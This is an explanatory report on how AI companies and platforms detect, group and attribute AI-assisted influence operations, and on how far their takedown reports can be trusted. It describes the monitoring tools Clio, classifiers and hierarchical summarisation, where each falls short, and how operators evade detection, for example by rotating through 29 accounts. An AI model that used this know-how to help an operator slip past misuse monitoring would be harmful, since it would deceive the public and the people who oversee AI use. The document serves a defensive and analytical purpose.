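# Attribution of AI-Enabled Influence Operations and the Reliability of Takedown Reports

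## What takedown reports are and what they claim

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against foreign rivals, political parties against domestic opponents, and marketing firms for paying clients. They usually use fake social media accounts, often along with websites made to look like local newspapers, and increasingly an AI model that writes the posts. When a company finds an operation on its service, it can remove the accounts, a step known as a takedown. Many companies then publish a takedown report, in which they say what they removed, who they think was responsible and how far the operation spread. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about these cases because the companies hold most of the evidence.

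Much of the vocabulary comes from cybersecurity. A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators judge to be under common control. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the accounts day to day, and the sponsor is the client, party or state that pays for or directs the operator. Attribution is the judgement about who ran, paid for or directed the operation. An operation can be attributed to a place, an organisation or a state, and moving up a level requires new evidence. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a cluster that likely originated in China and likely supported activities in line with the Communist Party's interests, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

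Operators and sponsors are easy to confuse. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research organisation in Latin America that Russian operatives appear to have controlled through an invented identity. They recruited local people to do research, who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. An investigator who traced only the staff would have mistaken it for a Latin American project.

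Publishers also disagree about what counts as an influence operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers efforts to manipulate political, civic and public discourse by deception or covert influence, whoever is behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a similar definition, based on hidden identity or intentions. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, polices "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models will assist influence operations, counts only activity by one state aimed at another. When a French advertising agency runs fake news sites for private clients, that is an influence operation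 under Anthropic's definition but not under the one in *InfoOps Bench*. Readers therefore cannot simply add up or compare totals from different publishers.

### How the reporting began

Public reporting of this kind goes back to the 2016 US presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, used Facebook, Twitter, Google and other services to reach American voters. Before that election, the platforms generally had no clear policy against such operations and no team in charge of preventing them (François and douek, 2021, *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*). Facebook's first public step was a white paper in April 2017, in which the company wrote that it could not make a definitive attribution, but that its data did "not contradict" the US intelligence finding against Russia. In September it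 published figures on accounts and advertising. Two weeks later, Twitter disclosed that it had found counterparts on its own service for 22 of the roughly 450 accounts Facebook had shared. Google followed on 30 October, a day before a congressional hearing.

Takedown reporting was not planned, but it became routine. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018 and moved to monthly reports in March 2020. Twitter announced a public archive of accounts and posts in October 2018. Google's Threat Analysis Group began a quarterly bulletin in May 2020, with a sentence or two on each campaign. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3. Twitter's figure is lower partly because its archive included only operations that the company could reliably tie to a government or a state-linked actor. Twitter could therefore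 remove the accounts of a campaign with an unknown sponsor without adding them to the archive.

Meta still publishes takedown reports, though less often. Its own list shows quarterly reports for late 2024 and a half-yearly one by March 2026. The next report, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), gives a running total of at least 135 countries targeted by networks from 81 countries.

AI companies began publishing takedown reports later. OpenAI started in February 2024, when Microsoft's threat intelligence team also published its own findings on the same actors. OpenAI's first report devoted to influence operations came that May. It included an Israeli operation that, according to Michigan Public (2024), used AI to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and to invent biographies for fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives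 a total of more than 40 networks by October 2025, including hackers and scammers as well as propagandists. The latest report in the series, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October 2026 and covers one Russian and one Iranian case.

Anthropic began publishing takedown reports in April 2025. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who ran more than 100 social media accounts for paying clients and used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or comment. The clients' messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic had not confirmed a state link. By September 2026 the company was publishing nine influence cases at once. Google reports both as a platform owner, through YouTube, and as an AI developer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) draws on abuse reports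 from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What each kind of company can see

An AI company can see users' prompts, the outputs, uploaded files and the details of the accounts users registered. A social media platform can see which accounts posted, who administers a page, when someone renamed it and how many people viewed the content. According to Anthropic, a platform usually encounters an operation once its content is already circulating, while an AI company may catch it during planning and drafting but loses sight of it once the content goes live. To find out what happened next, Anthropic relies on open-source research (searches of publicly available material), data from other companies and published reporting.

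OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) combines the two views in a case that OpenAI named "No Bell". The investigation began with a lead from Meta. OpenAI could see a ChatGPT user writing articles on African politics, mostly prompting in English but sometimes pasting in Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager. Facebook's page settings also showed that a few of the pages carrying the material had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. One of these pages, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it second-hand.

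The AI company and the social media platform may both be unable to see how content gets from the model to the accounts that post it. In another case from the same collection, "Fish Food", OpenAI found its model's comments, word for word, on a range of X and Telegram accounts. None of those accounts declared any connection to Rybar, the Russian network whose branded channels also carried the user's material. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got there. Someone may have pasted them in by hand, passed them to a contractor, or fed them to a posting tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes threat activity as seldom limited to one platform and not always limited to one AI model, so a single company's report is likely to cover only part of an operation.

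AI companies know least about the audience an operation reaches, because operators distribute their content on other companies' services. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that AI helped operators produce more content and translate it but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

### Five claims, and how they come apart

An invented example helps distinguish the parts of a report. Suppose a small coastal country is about to sell its ferry port to a foreign bidder, and an AI company publishes the following findings. The company has banned nine accounts that wrote comments against the sale. One team controlled all nine. The comments appeared on Facebook and X under the names of about 60 supposed residents, and on a website posing as a local newspaper. An advertising agency in a neighbouring country ran the team. Hardly anyone outside the team's own accounts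 responded.

That is five sentences after the set-up, and five separate claims.

| Claim | In the ferry port case | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| These accounts used our service | Nine accounts asked the model for comments against the sale | The company's records of prompts, outputs and log-ins |
| They belong together | One team controlled all nine | A shared payment card, the same working hours, the same pasted instructions |
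| Their output appeared in these places | 60 profiles and one website carried the comments | Searches that match the model's text to published posts |
| This party ran them | An agency in the neighbouring country | The agency's name on an uploaded invoice, backed by company records |
| They had this much reach | Almost none | View counts, replies, followers, any pick-up by the press |

The first claim is the safest because it comes directly from the company's own logs, although a stolen or resold account can still put the wrong person's name on the activity. Each of the other claims can be wrong while the rest are right. If the invoice belongs to a freelancer who once did a different job for the agency, the attribution is wrong, but the nine accounts, the shared control and the 60 profiles are still as described. If a radio host read one of the comments on air, where no search would find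 it, only the claim about reach is wrong. One of the nine accounts may also belong to a real resident who opposes the sale and copied a set of instructions from a friend. In that case, the company has put a citizen into a foreign cluster and banned an honest user, although it may still be right about the agency.

In October 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in the third category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks the spread of an operation from one to six. It did so mainly because the operation appeared to have "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had placed articles on the sites by exploiting technical flaws, without the administrators' knowledge. A year later OpenAI lowered its rating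 to the second category, but still held that the activity came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company.

Attributions can also change. In February 2019 Twitter announced that it had wrongly connected 228 accounts to Russia and now had better grounds to link them to Venezuela. François and douek cite this as a sign of how hard attribution is. In 2025 Meta revised its view of a persistent Iranian operation, which its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) now attributes to "Endless Mayfly". Neither correction means that the accounts were innocent.

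The Twitter case shows a limit to this separation, however. The 228 accounts had been part of the published Russian set, so the mistake about who ran them also meant that they had been grouped with the wrong accounts. Wrongly adding an account to a cluster also adds its log-in location to the evidence for attribution and its followers to the estimate of reach. A reader who doubts the grouping should therefore have less confidence in the later claims too, but doubt about reach is no reason to doubt the earlier ones.

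Companies often acknowledge such differences in strength within a single case. In its September 2026 collection, for example, Anthropic names a French advertising agency, LKM Company, as the operator of about 70 supposedly independent news sites. The evidence for common control is strong. The sites shared one hosting set-up, their owners had registered the domains within ten weeks, and on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The content suggested that the sponsors were one or more customers with a stake in that conflict, but Anthropic could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government directed the work. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic examined drew little visible response.

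OpenAI's report of August 2026 on the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel, has a similar gap. OpenAI judged that the ChatGPT accounts promoting the institute "very likely" originated in Russia, and it matched their posts to five platforms. It also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were related to the operators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, later reported that researchers say the institute falsely presented them as affiliated. That is good evidence of a false front, but it has no bearing on whether the operators were in Russia, for which readers still depend on OpenAI.

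### The order of the work

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in the work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Attribution happens only "where the evidence allows", so a company may ban a cluster of accounts without learning who ran it. Published reports tend to put attribution first, though investigators may have reached it late and with the least certainty. OpenAI's reports, for example, usually open with a section called "Actor", then cover behaviour, what the model produced, and impact.

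In the ferry port case, an investigator starts with one suspicious account, or a tip from a platform, and works outwards to the other eight accounts. The investigator then searches for the comments on Facebook, X and elsewhere. Once these are collected, the investigator tries to identify who is responsible, using technical traces, language, working hours and whatever the operators typed about themselves, including progress reports for their bosses. The next step is to estimate the audience, mostly from other companies' figures. The AI company then decides whether to publish and how much evidence to release, and it has commercial and political reasons to make the case look larger or smaller. Finally, people outside the company have to test its findings with whatever evidence it chose to release.

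## Finding the accounts and tracing what they posted

The ferry port investigation began with one suspicious account. Such an account is hard to find on a large service because propagandists ask a model for much the same things as everyone else. A request for 50 short posts about electricity prices could come from a marketing student, a trade union or a troll farm. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with its models. To see such patterns, a company needs software to compare very large numbers of conversations.

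### Classifiers and summaries

The usual starting point is a classifier, a model trained to score a prompt or a reply for a particular kind of harm. Classifiers need little computing power, and a company can use them to block a reply that scores badly or count how often a user triggers a warning. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that a classifier reduces each exchange to a number and so misses conduct that is harmful only in bulk. For example, posting 60 comments against a port sale under invented names breaks the rules, but no single exchange would show this because each comment is allowed on its own. Classifiers also tend to find only the harms that their developers trained them to find.

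Anthropic built a system called Clio to look for patterns across many users (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first reads each conversation and notes attributes such as its topic and language. Clio converts the topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the embeddings. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary, and Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

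Tamkin and colleagues call these groups "clusters", but investigators use the word differently. Each group contains conversations about similar things, and the people who held those conversations may not know one another.

Clio would ordinarily miss a small operation because, to protect privacy, it discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that would be discarded. For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to individual accounts.

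These safety runs exposed networks that no single conversation would have revealed. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and none of the conversations broke a rule. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Staff investigated the accounts further, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to select conversations about US politics, then ran Clio on them. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited even when no one hid who was behind it.

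Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. A model rated how concerning conversations were on a scale from one to five, and Anthropic compared these ratings with the classifiers' flags for each group of conversations. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and players calculating combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the rating model as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the rating model and the classifiers share. It also covers misuse in general and gives no error rate for propaganda.

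Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, because it relies on patterns across many conversations, and that it cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. A careful operator with one account might never stand out. Hierarchical summarisation, Anthropic's other method, examines a single user in depth. A model summarises each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), in a few hundred tokens that describe what the user seemed to want and what happened. A second pass takes hundreds of these summaries, usually from the same user, and produces a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and citations to typical exchanges. The rating determines which reports go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer agrees that the reported behaviour looks harmful, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others. The random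 sample helps them notice if the cited exchanges are unrepresentative, such as the three worst out of a thousand.

Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. At that rate, the final report on a user with 300 exchanges would draw on about 12 inaccurate summaries. Sumers and colleagues found the final reports highly reliable in practice but acknowledge that their quality is harder to measure. Their tests also involved Claude operating a computer desktop, where the worst real misuse they saw was a little advertising spam. Anthropic used classifiers, Clio and hierarchical summarisation together in its first published influence case, the network of more than 100 accounts run for paying clients, but did not report how much each contributed.

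### Tips, leads and human review

Many investigations start outside the company. Nimmo writes in *Network analysis and attribution*, a handbook chapter from his time at the research firm Graphika, that the first clue is the hardest to find and often comes from a concerned user or, more rarely, a platform. Facebook, for example, passed 21 suspect accounts to researchers at the Atlantic Council, who used them to expose a Russian operation known as "Secondary Infektion". When there is no tip, Nimmo advises looking for things that do not fit, such as a Facebook page that claims to be based in Niger but has managers in Senegal and Portugal.

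Two of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, pointed the company towards a Russian-speaking user in Bangui who was producing daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's report that an operator had returned to its service led Anthropic to a Kenyan account that was generating political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Anthropic credits the other seven cases to its own "detections" or "investigations". Readers cannot tell from those words whether a classifier, a summary or an analyst's search first flagged the activity, so they cannot use the cases to judge how well any of these tools work.

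Whatever the source of the lead, a person is supposed to read the evidence before Anthropic acts. The company does not automatically ban accounts that appear in a Clio group. A small number of authorised staff read the flagged conversations in a secure environment.

### Why a single flag proves little

Suppose a service has a billion accounts, 10,000 of which belong to influence operations. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 operation accounts and 999,990 others, so under 1% of the flagged accounts belong to influence operations.

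Further evidence is easier to add if the calculation uses odds. Before any flag, the odds that an account belongs to an operation are 1 to 99,999. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag an operation account as an ordinary one (0.9 divided by 0.001), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 111. A second signal of the same quality multiplies them by 900 again, to about 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The second multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that an ordinary account wrongly flagged by one is no more likely than any other ordinary account to be wrongly flagged by the other.

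| Evidence required | Operation accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 9,000 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 8,100 | 1,000 | 89% |
| Two signals, where the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 8,100 | 99,999 | 7.5% |
| Two signals, where the second repeats half of them | 8,100 | 499,995 | 1.6% |

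In practice, different signals often wrongly flag the same genuine accounts. Members of a real residents' association might all paste the same letter against the port sale on the same evening, after the same meeting. Detectors for similar text and synchronised posting would both flag them, but only because the meeting caused both patterns. Requiring a second signal also makes the service miss more operation accounts, 1,900 instead of 1,000 in the example.

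The same caution applies when organisations confirm one another's findings. In the Central African case, Anthropic credits All Eyes on Wagner with helping to start its review and with independently confirming who the people were. The project may well have been right, but if it had started with the wrong name, it would probably have repeated the mistake when confirming it. Evidence that the tipster could not have seen, such as the user's conversations with Claude, deserves more weight.

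### What research on behaviour has measured

Now that models write fluent text in any language, some researchers try to identify propagandists by what their accounts do rather than what they write. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tests this approach on Reddit. It starts with 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm. Most had no retrievable activity and others had too little, which left 99. It compares these with 11,965 ordinary users from the same years, 2015 to 2018.

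The researchers treated each user's history as a series of situations and choices. In each of 12 situations, such as having just received a hostile reply, a user can take one of six actions, such as starting a thread, commenting on a post or waiting for a response. The researchers estimated how likely each user was to take each action in each situation, which gives 72 numbers per user, and trained a classifier on these numbers to distinguish trolls from ordinary users. They measured success with macro-F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of accounts caught, and averages the result over the two groups. The best behavioural method scored 94.9%, while a classifier that used only the text scored 91.2%. With only three actions per account, the gap widened to 91.4% against 74.2%.

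The trolls were recognisable because they opened threads and commented on posts but rarely replied to anyone. About half of them devoted some 85% of their actions to new threads. They were also more likely to post in quick succession. They posted again within a minute 25% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary users.

With ten actions per account, the best method wrongly flagged 211 of 2,475 samples from ordinary users (8.5%) and missed 276 of 2,475 samples from trolls (11%). The troll samples came from 99 accounts, each tested 25 times. A much simpler method, which counts short sequences of actions and the gaps between them, did almost as well at that length, with a macro-F1 of 89.8% against 90.2%. The test used an even mix of trolls and ordinary users, which no real service has. With the same error rates, the invented service with a billion accounts would flag about 85 million ordinary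 users, and only about one in 9,600 flagged accounts would be a troll. Schneider and colleagues recommend combining behaviour with text and sending doubtful cases to analysts.

Three of the 99 trolls escaped detection every time. They mostly replied to other people, and their posts showed no clear sign of state influence. Reddit may have listed them by mistake, or it may have had evidence that outsiders lack, such as network addresses. It is impossible to tell which from the study, because Reddit's list is its only basis for labelling accounts as trolls. The trolls were also people following a routine, before AI models could run accounts. An operator who uses a model to choose when accounts reply, as in Anthropic's first influence case, could give them more varied habits. In simulations of hijacked accounts, where the first half of each account's activity came from a genuine user, detection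 based on behaviour no longer worked better than detection based on text (86.1% against 86.6%).

### Grouping the accounts

Investigators get further by working outwards from an account they already confidently link to the operation. If another account shares a payment card with a known troll, the odds that it is also a troll start much higher than 1 to 99,999, so a modest further signal can be enough to identify it.

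Some shared working material is distinctive enough to be strong evidence of common control. In one of the September 2026 cases, a single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade limits and detection. But a program called "fake_news_3.py" requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts every time, a combination that two unconnected people would be unlikely to choose. Anthropic also grouped accounts that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, although they did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate. The operators all used the same AI agent platform and followed the same playbook, and one had loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for the others to reuse.

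Other evidence comes from outside the AI service. Nimmo describes how the researcher Lawrence Alexander connected 19 websites run by the Internet Research Agency through their Google Analytics codes, which let a site's owner count visitors. A shared hosting identifier connected about 70 fake news sites in a network that Anthropic reported. Timing can also help. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics about the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood under a single hashtag, in a campaign that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Investigators could recognise new "Secondary Infektion" accounts because the accounts so consistently gave almost no biographical detail, posted one article on the day they were created and never posted again.

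Any of these traces can also make unrelated people look like one operator. Tamkin and colleagues found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. A reseller's customers may share a payment card or network address but have nothing else in common. People who use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location, may also share a network address. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so the attacker's traffic appeared under the victim's account. People also reuse and share prompts and files. The Kenyan operator used one template, word for word, for political tweets and for retail brands. Another operator in the September 2026 collection was building a course to teach his or her workflow. If the course finds students, they will use the same prompts, files and batch sizes without having the same employer.

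Merging separate operations makes one look larger than it is, but investigators can also make the opposite mistake and split one operation into several. Anthropic found set-ups so centralised that the people producing content did not need to coordinate or even know one another, and their accounts may show few direct links. An operator who drafts with one company's model and translates with another's will appear as two unrelated users, one in each company's records. Splitting an operation makes each part look minor and can add several entries to the public count instead of one.

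Investigators sometimes can't establish whether an account belongs to a known operation. While investigating a cluster it calls "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI noticed an X account that had posted a cartoon made with ChatGPT, as well as images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", had shared. OpenAI judged the overlap insufficient to establish a connection, though it thought the images reinforced the impression of one. This caution was sound because anyone can repost a picture. Nimmo makes the same point about memes from the Internet Research Agency, which many real Americans shared because they liked them. He recommends giving every account its own confidence level, with reasons. A published total such as "250 accounts" rarely preserves those differences, so the evidence may be weaker for some of the accounts than for others.

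### Matching output to published posts

To learn where its model's output went, an AI company looks for off-platform matches, which are links between text or images made with the model and something published elsewhere. The simplest is an exact match. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces an example from OpenAI's February 2026 report, in which six X accounts posted six comments from a batch that one ChatGPT account had generated. Six matches are very unlikely to be coincidental, and they also tie the X accounts to one another.

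For longer texts, Nimmo suggests searching for a sentence or two from the third paragraph or below, in quotation marks, because operators often rewrite headlines and openings but seldom change the rest. Mistakes are especially useful. One suspected Russian article spelled Salisbury, the English city where a former Russian agent was poisoned, as "Solsbury", and searching for that spelling returned far fewer irrelevant results. Short texts are harder to trace because unrelated people may write the same words. If the ferry port team had asked its model for "Well said, our port is not for sale", dozens of real residents might have written the same sentence.

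When operators edit or translate the output, investigators can find only near matches. They then have to judge how many other writers could have produced something similar. For example, two articles based on the same news agency story will share facts, quotations and perhaps whole clauses, even if neither writer has seen the other's work.

A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture, and Nimmo advises trying several search engines because their results differ. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) places an original photograph of a data centre beside an AI-edited version that a likely inauthentic account posted on X. An edited picture can be better evidence than an unaltered copy, because anyone can find the original but few people have the edited version before it appears online. Matching is harder when the output changes form. The Bangladeshi operator turned Claude's text into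 narrated video, and Anthropic found videos matching the operation's output on several channels but could not identify the specific channels that published all of it.

A match shows that the same words or image existed in two places, but not who posted them or how they got there, as the "Fish Food" case showed. Nor does it show that the model was the original author. The Kenyan user often pasted in tweets that somebody had already drafted and asked Claude to make them sound more human, so the political message came from elsewhere. If the published post came before the exchange with the model, the user may have copied it in for translation or comment. The AI company can check which came first because its records hold the time of each exchange, but a reader who sees only a screenshot of the post cannot.

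### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the International Burke Institute began with matches like these. The users connected through VPNs and prompted ChatGPT in Russian. They asked for social media comments, mostly in English, without any linguistic sign of a Russian writer. OpenAI matched some of the comments to accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others to apparently ordinary users who posted little except its articles. On Substack, the institute's account posted generated replies under real writers' posts, usually with a request to follow its channel.

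One of the users also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Some of those channels also promoted the institute. The repeated requests for summaries suggest that this user had a continuing role, though the logos alone could have been the work of a freelance designer.

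The posts led the investigators to the institute's website. OpenAI's models had not written the articles there, so the investigators could not trace them through the company's logs and turned to open sources. They reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One was Yunas Samad's work on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, published by Cambridge University Press, but the website credited it to a professor at the University of Nottingham. Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute had co-written another, which the website ran with the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist.

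The figure of 34 out of 36 covers articles attached to named experts, not the site's reports on individual countries, which promoted the institute's "sovereignty index". That index ranks Russia fourth in the world (Šlerka, 2026, *International Burke Institute*). Quiroz-Gutierrez slightly overstated the finding by reporting that 34 of the 36 were real articles misattributed to other authors. OpenAI had found that 34 were copied, but described wrong names on only some of them.

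An article about Germany referred to the country's "traffic-light" coalition as "the Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that the text was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language. The slip is good evidence that the draft was in a Slavic language, but it does not show which one or where the writer was.

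Outsiders could check much of this without OpenAI's records. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank that published her article, and that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. Šlerka contacted a Czech professor on the list, Radim Polčák, who had no idea what the institute was. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. He also searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found nothing published on the site before October 2025. Some articles in OpenAI's sample are dated September 2025, so either the archive missed them or the site backdated them. After OpenAI published its report, the site replaced Howell's name with Hooper's, which shows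 that whoever ran it was paying attention.

The institute rejected the accusations. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, it said that it operates in Israel and maintains a library of scholars' work "with full source attribution", which the Howell article contradicts. Its better argument, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, is that third parties who cite its work are not thereby cooperating with it. That is true, and it would be a serious objection if the Russian users had only shared links. But the institute's own Substack account posted their generated replies, so someone with access to that account was either one of the ChatGPT users or in contact with them.

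The match does not show who owned the website, who wrote its reports, or what role was played by the few people in Israel who may have represented the institute. OpenAI could not determine that role. Šlerka also reports public traces that connect the institute to real people there. The social media posts are consistent with these people being knowing partners, recruits who believed in the project, or founders whose institute someone else took over. Meta later disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and according to Brandt it found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites. Meta acted after reviewing information from OpenAI, so its agreement is not an independent discovery, but it could test the lead against its own account records.

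### Claude output in Russian state media

In the case Anthropic labels GTG-24015, it was much easier to identify where the material was published, because the outlets were openly Russian. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users had Claude prepare news for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor with links to Russia drew on Telegram channels to write Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American audience, and also supplied content to a Telegram channel presented as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Russian newswires and statements by the foreign intelligence service and the defence ministry to produce screen captions,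 tickers and voiceover scripts for live television.

The matches varied in strength. A post on the Telegram channel "Sputnik Moldova 2.0" was identical to Claude's text, and Anthropic observed no other exact matches for that text. RIA Novosti, a state news agency, published headlines that differed slightly from Claude's, and other pro-Kremlin publications then republished its article. A post by Sputnik Africa on X matched Claude's output exactly. Anthropic also reports at least one confirmed instance of the material airing on television.

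On this basis, Anthropic has high confidence that the users passed Claude's output to Russian state media, which then published it. The exact matches support this well. The RIA Novosti headlines would be weak evidence on their own, because state outlets routinely rewrite one another's stories and a journalist at the agency could have written a similar headline from the same source. They are more persuasive alongside the exact Telegram match and the user's former job. The republished copies don't strengthen the link to Claude, because they all come from the same article, but they do show how several outlets could appear to have confirmed a single claim.

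Anthropic gives the users a single label, GTG-24015, but describes them as individual actors and refers to "all four operations". It presents them as having the same kind of employer and using Claude in the same way. They may never have dealt with one another. The evidence doesn't establish that they were one team under one manager, although each of the four could still have worked for Russian state media.

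The matches also do not show how much these outlets rely on Claude. Anthropic searched for text it already held, so it could find Claude's contribution to a channel but not measure the rest of the channel's output. It says it cannot determine what share of a channel's output passed through these accounts. The outlets had professional editors and established audiences before any of the four users started using Claude.

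## Working out who is behind the accounts

Unlike Russia's state media, most operators publish under false names, so investigators need other evidence to identify them. The operator may also be working for someone else. In the ferry port case, somebody probably hired the advertising agency in the neighbouring country. The client could be a rival bidder, a local political party, or the neighbouring government, which may not want another country to control the port.

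### Four levels of attribution

| Level | In the ferry port case | What would support it | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | The team worked in the neighbouring country | Log-in locations, working hours, language | The team used a VPN and copied local habits |
| Operator | An advertising agency ran the team | An invoice, company records, staff names | The invoice belonged to a freelancer |
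| Sponsor | A rival bidder paid the agency | Payments, a contract, messages from the client | The payment was for other work |
| State direction | The neighbouring government gave the orders | Official instructions or approval | The bidder is state-owned but acted on its own |

Investigators may trace accounts to a country, an agency, a client or a government official, but a finding at one level does not establish the next. Log-ins from a neighbouring country do not identify the agency that ran the accounts, because many firms there could have done the work. Identifying the agency does not identify the client, because agencies have many clients. Even a payment from a state-owned ferry company would not show whether any minister knew about the campaign.

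Uncertainty also builds up from level to level. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure of the country, 80% sure of the agency if the country is right, and 50% sure that the rival bidder hired the agency if the agency is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38%. But investigators do not always go through the levels in order. An intelligence service might intercept a minister's instructions without learning which firm carried them out.

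In its September 2026 collection, Anthropic identifies who was responsible more precisely in some cases than in others. It places one operator in Kenya and calls the work "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition, but does not know the operator's real identity or organisation. It traced a Bangladeshi fake news operation to one person in Gaibandha District. Everything this person produced favoured the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. In the People's Mojahedin case, at least four people involved worked for official media outlets of the movement's political wing. Anthropic thinks it likely that the work was assigned centrally, but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

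In the Central African case, the attribution extends to state direction. Anthropic linked the user in Bangui to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner Group that reportedly came under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service in late 2023. This connects the user to the Russian state only if both the link to Politology and the reported change of control are correct. But the user also coordinated with Russian state media and the Russian cultural centre in Bangui, which is further evidence of a state role.

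Small differences in wording often show how specific an attribution is. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of statement. "Actors based in" a country identifies only the territory. "Individuals associated with" an organisation, such as a foreign army, leaves open whether they were carrying out government policy. An investigator who writes that an organisation acted on behalf of a country needs evidence of a tie between them, such as a procurement contract. The most specific statement names the people, their organisation and the authority they worked under. Phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" fit none of these categories because they could describe anything from a cash payment to a favourable mention on state television.

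### Pamment and Smith's framework

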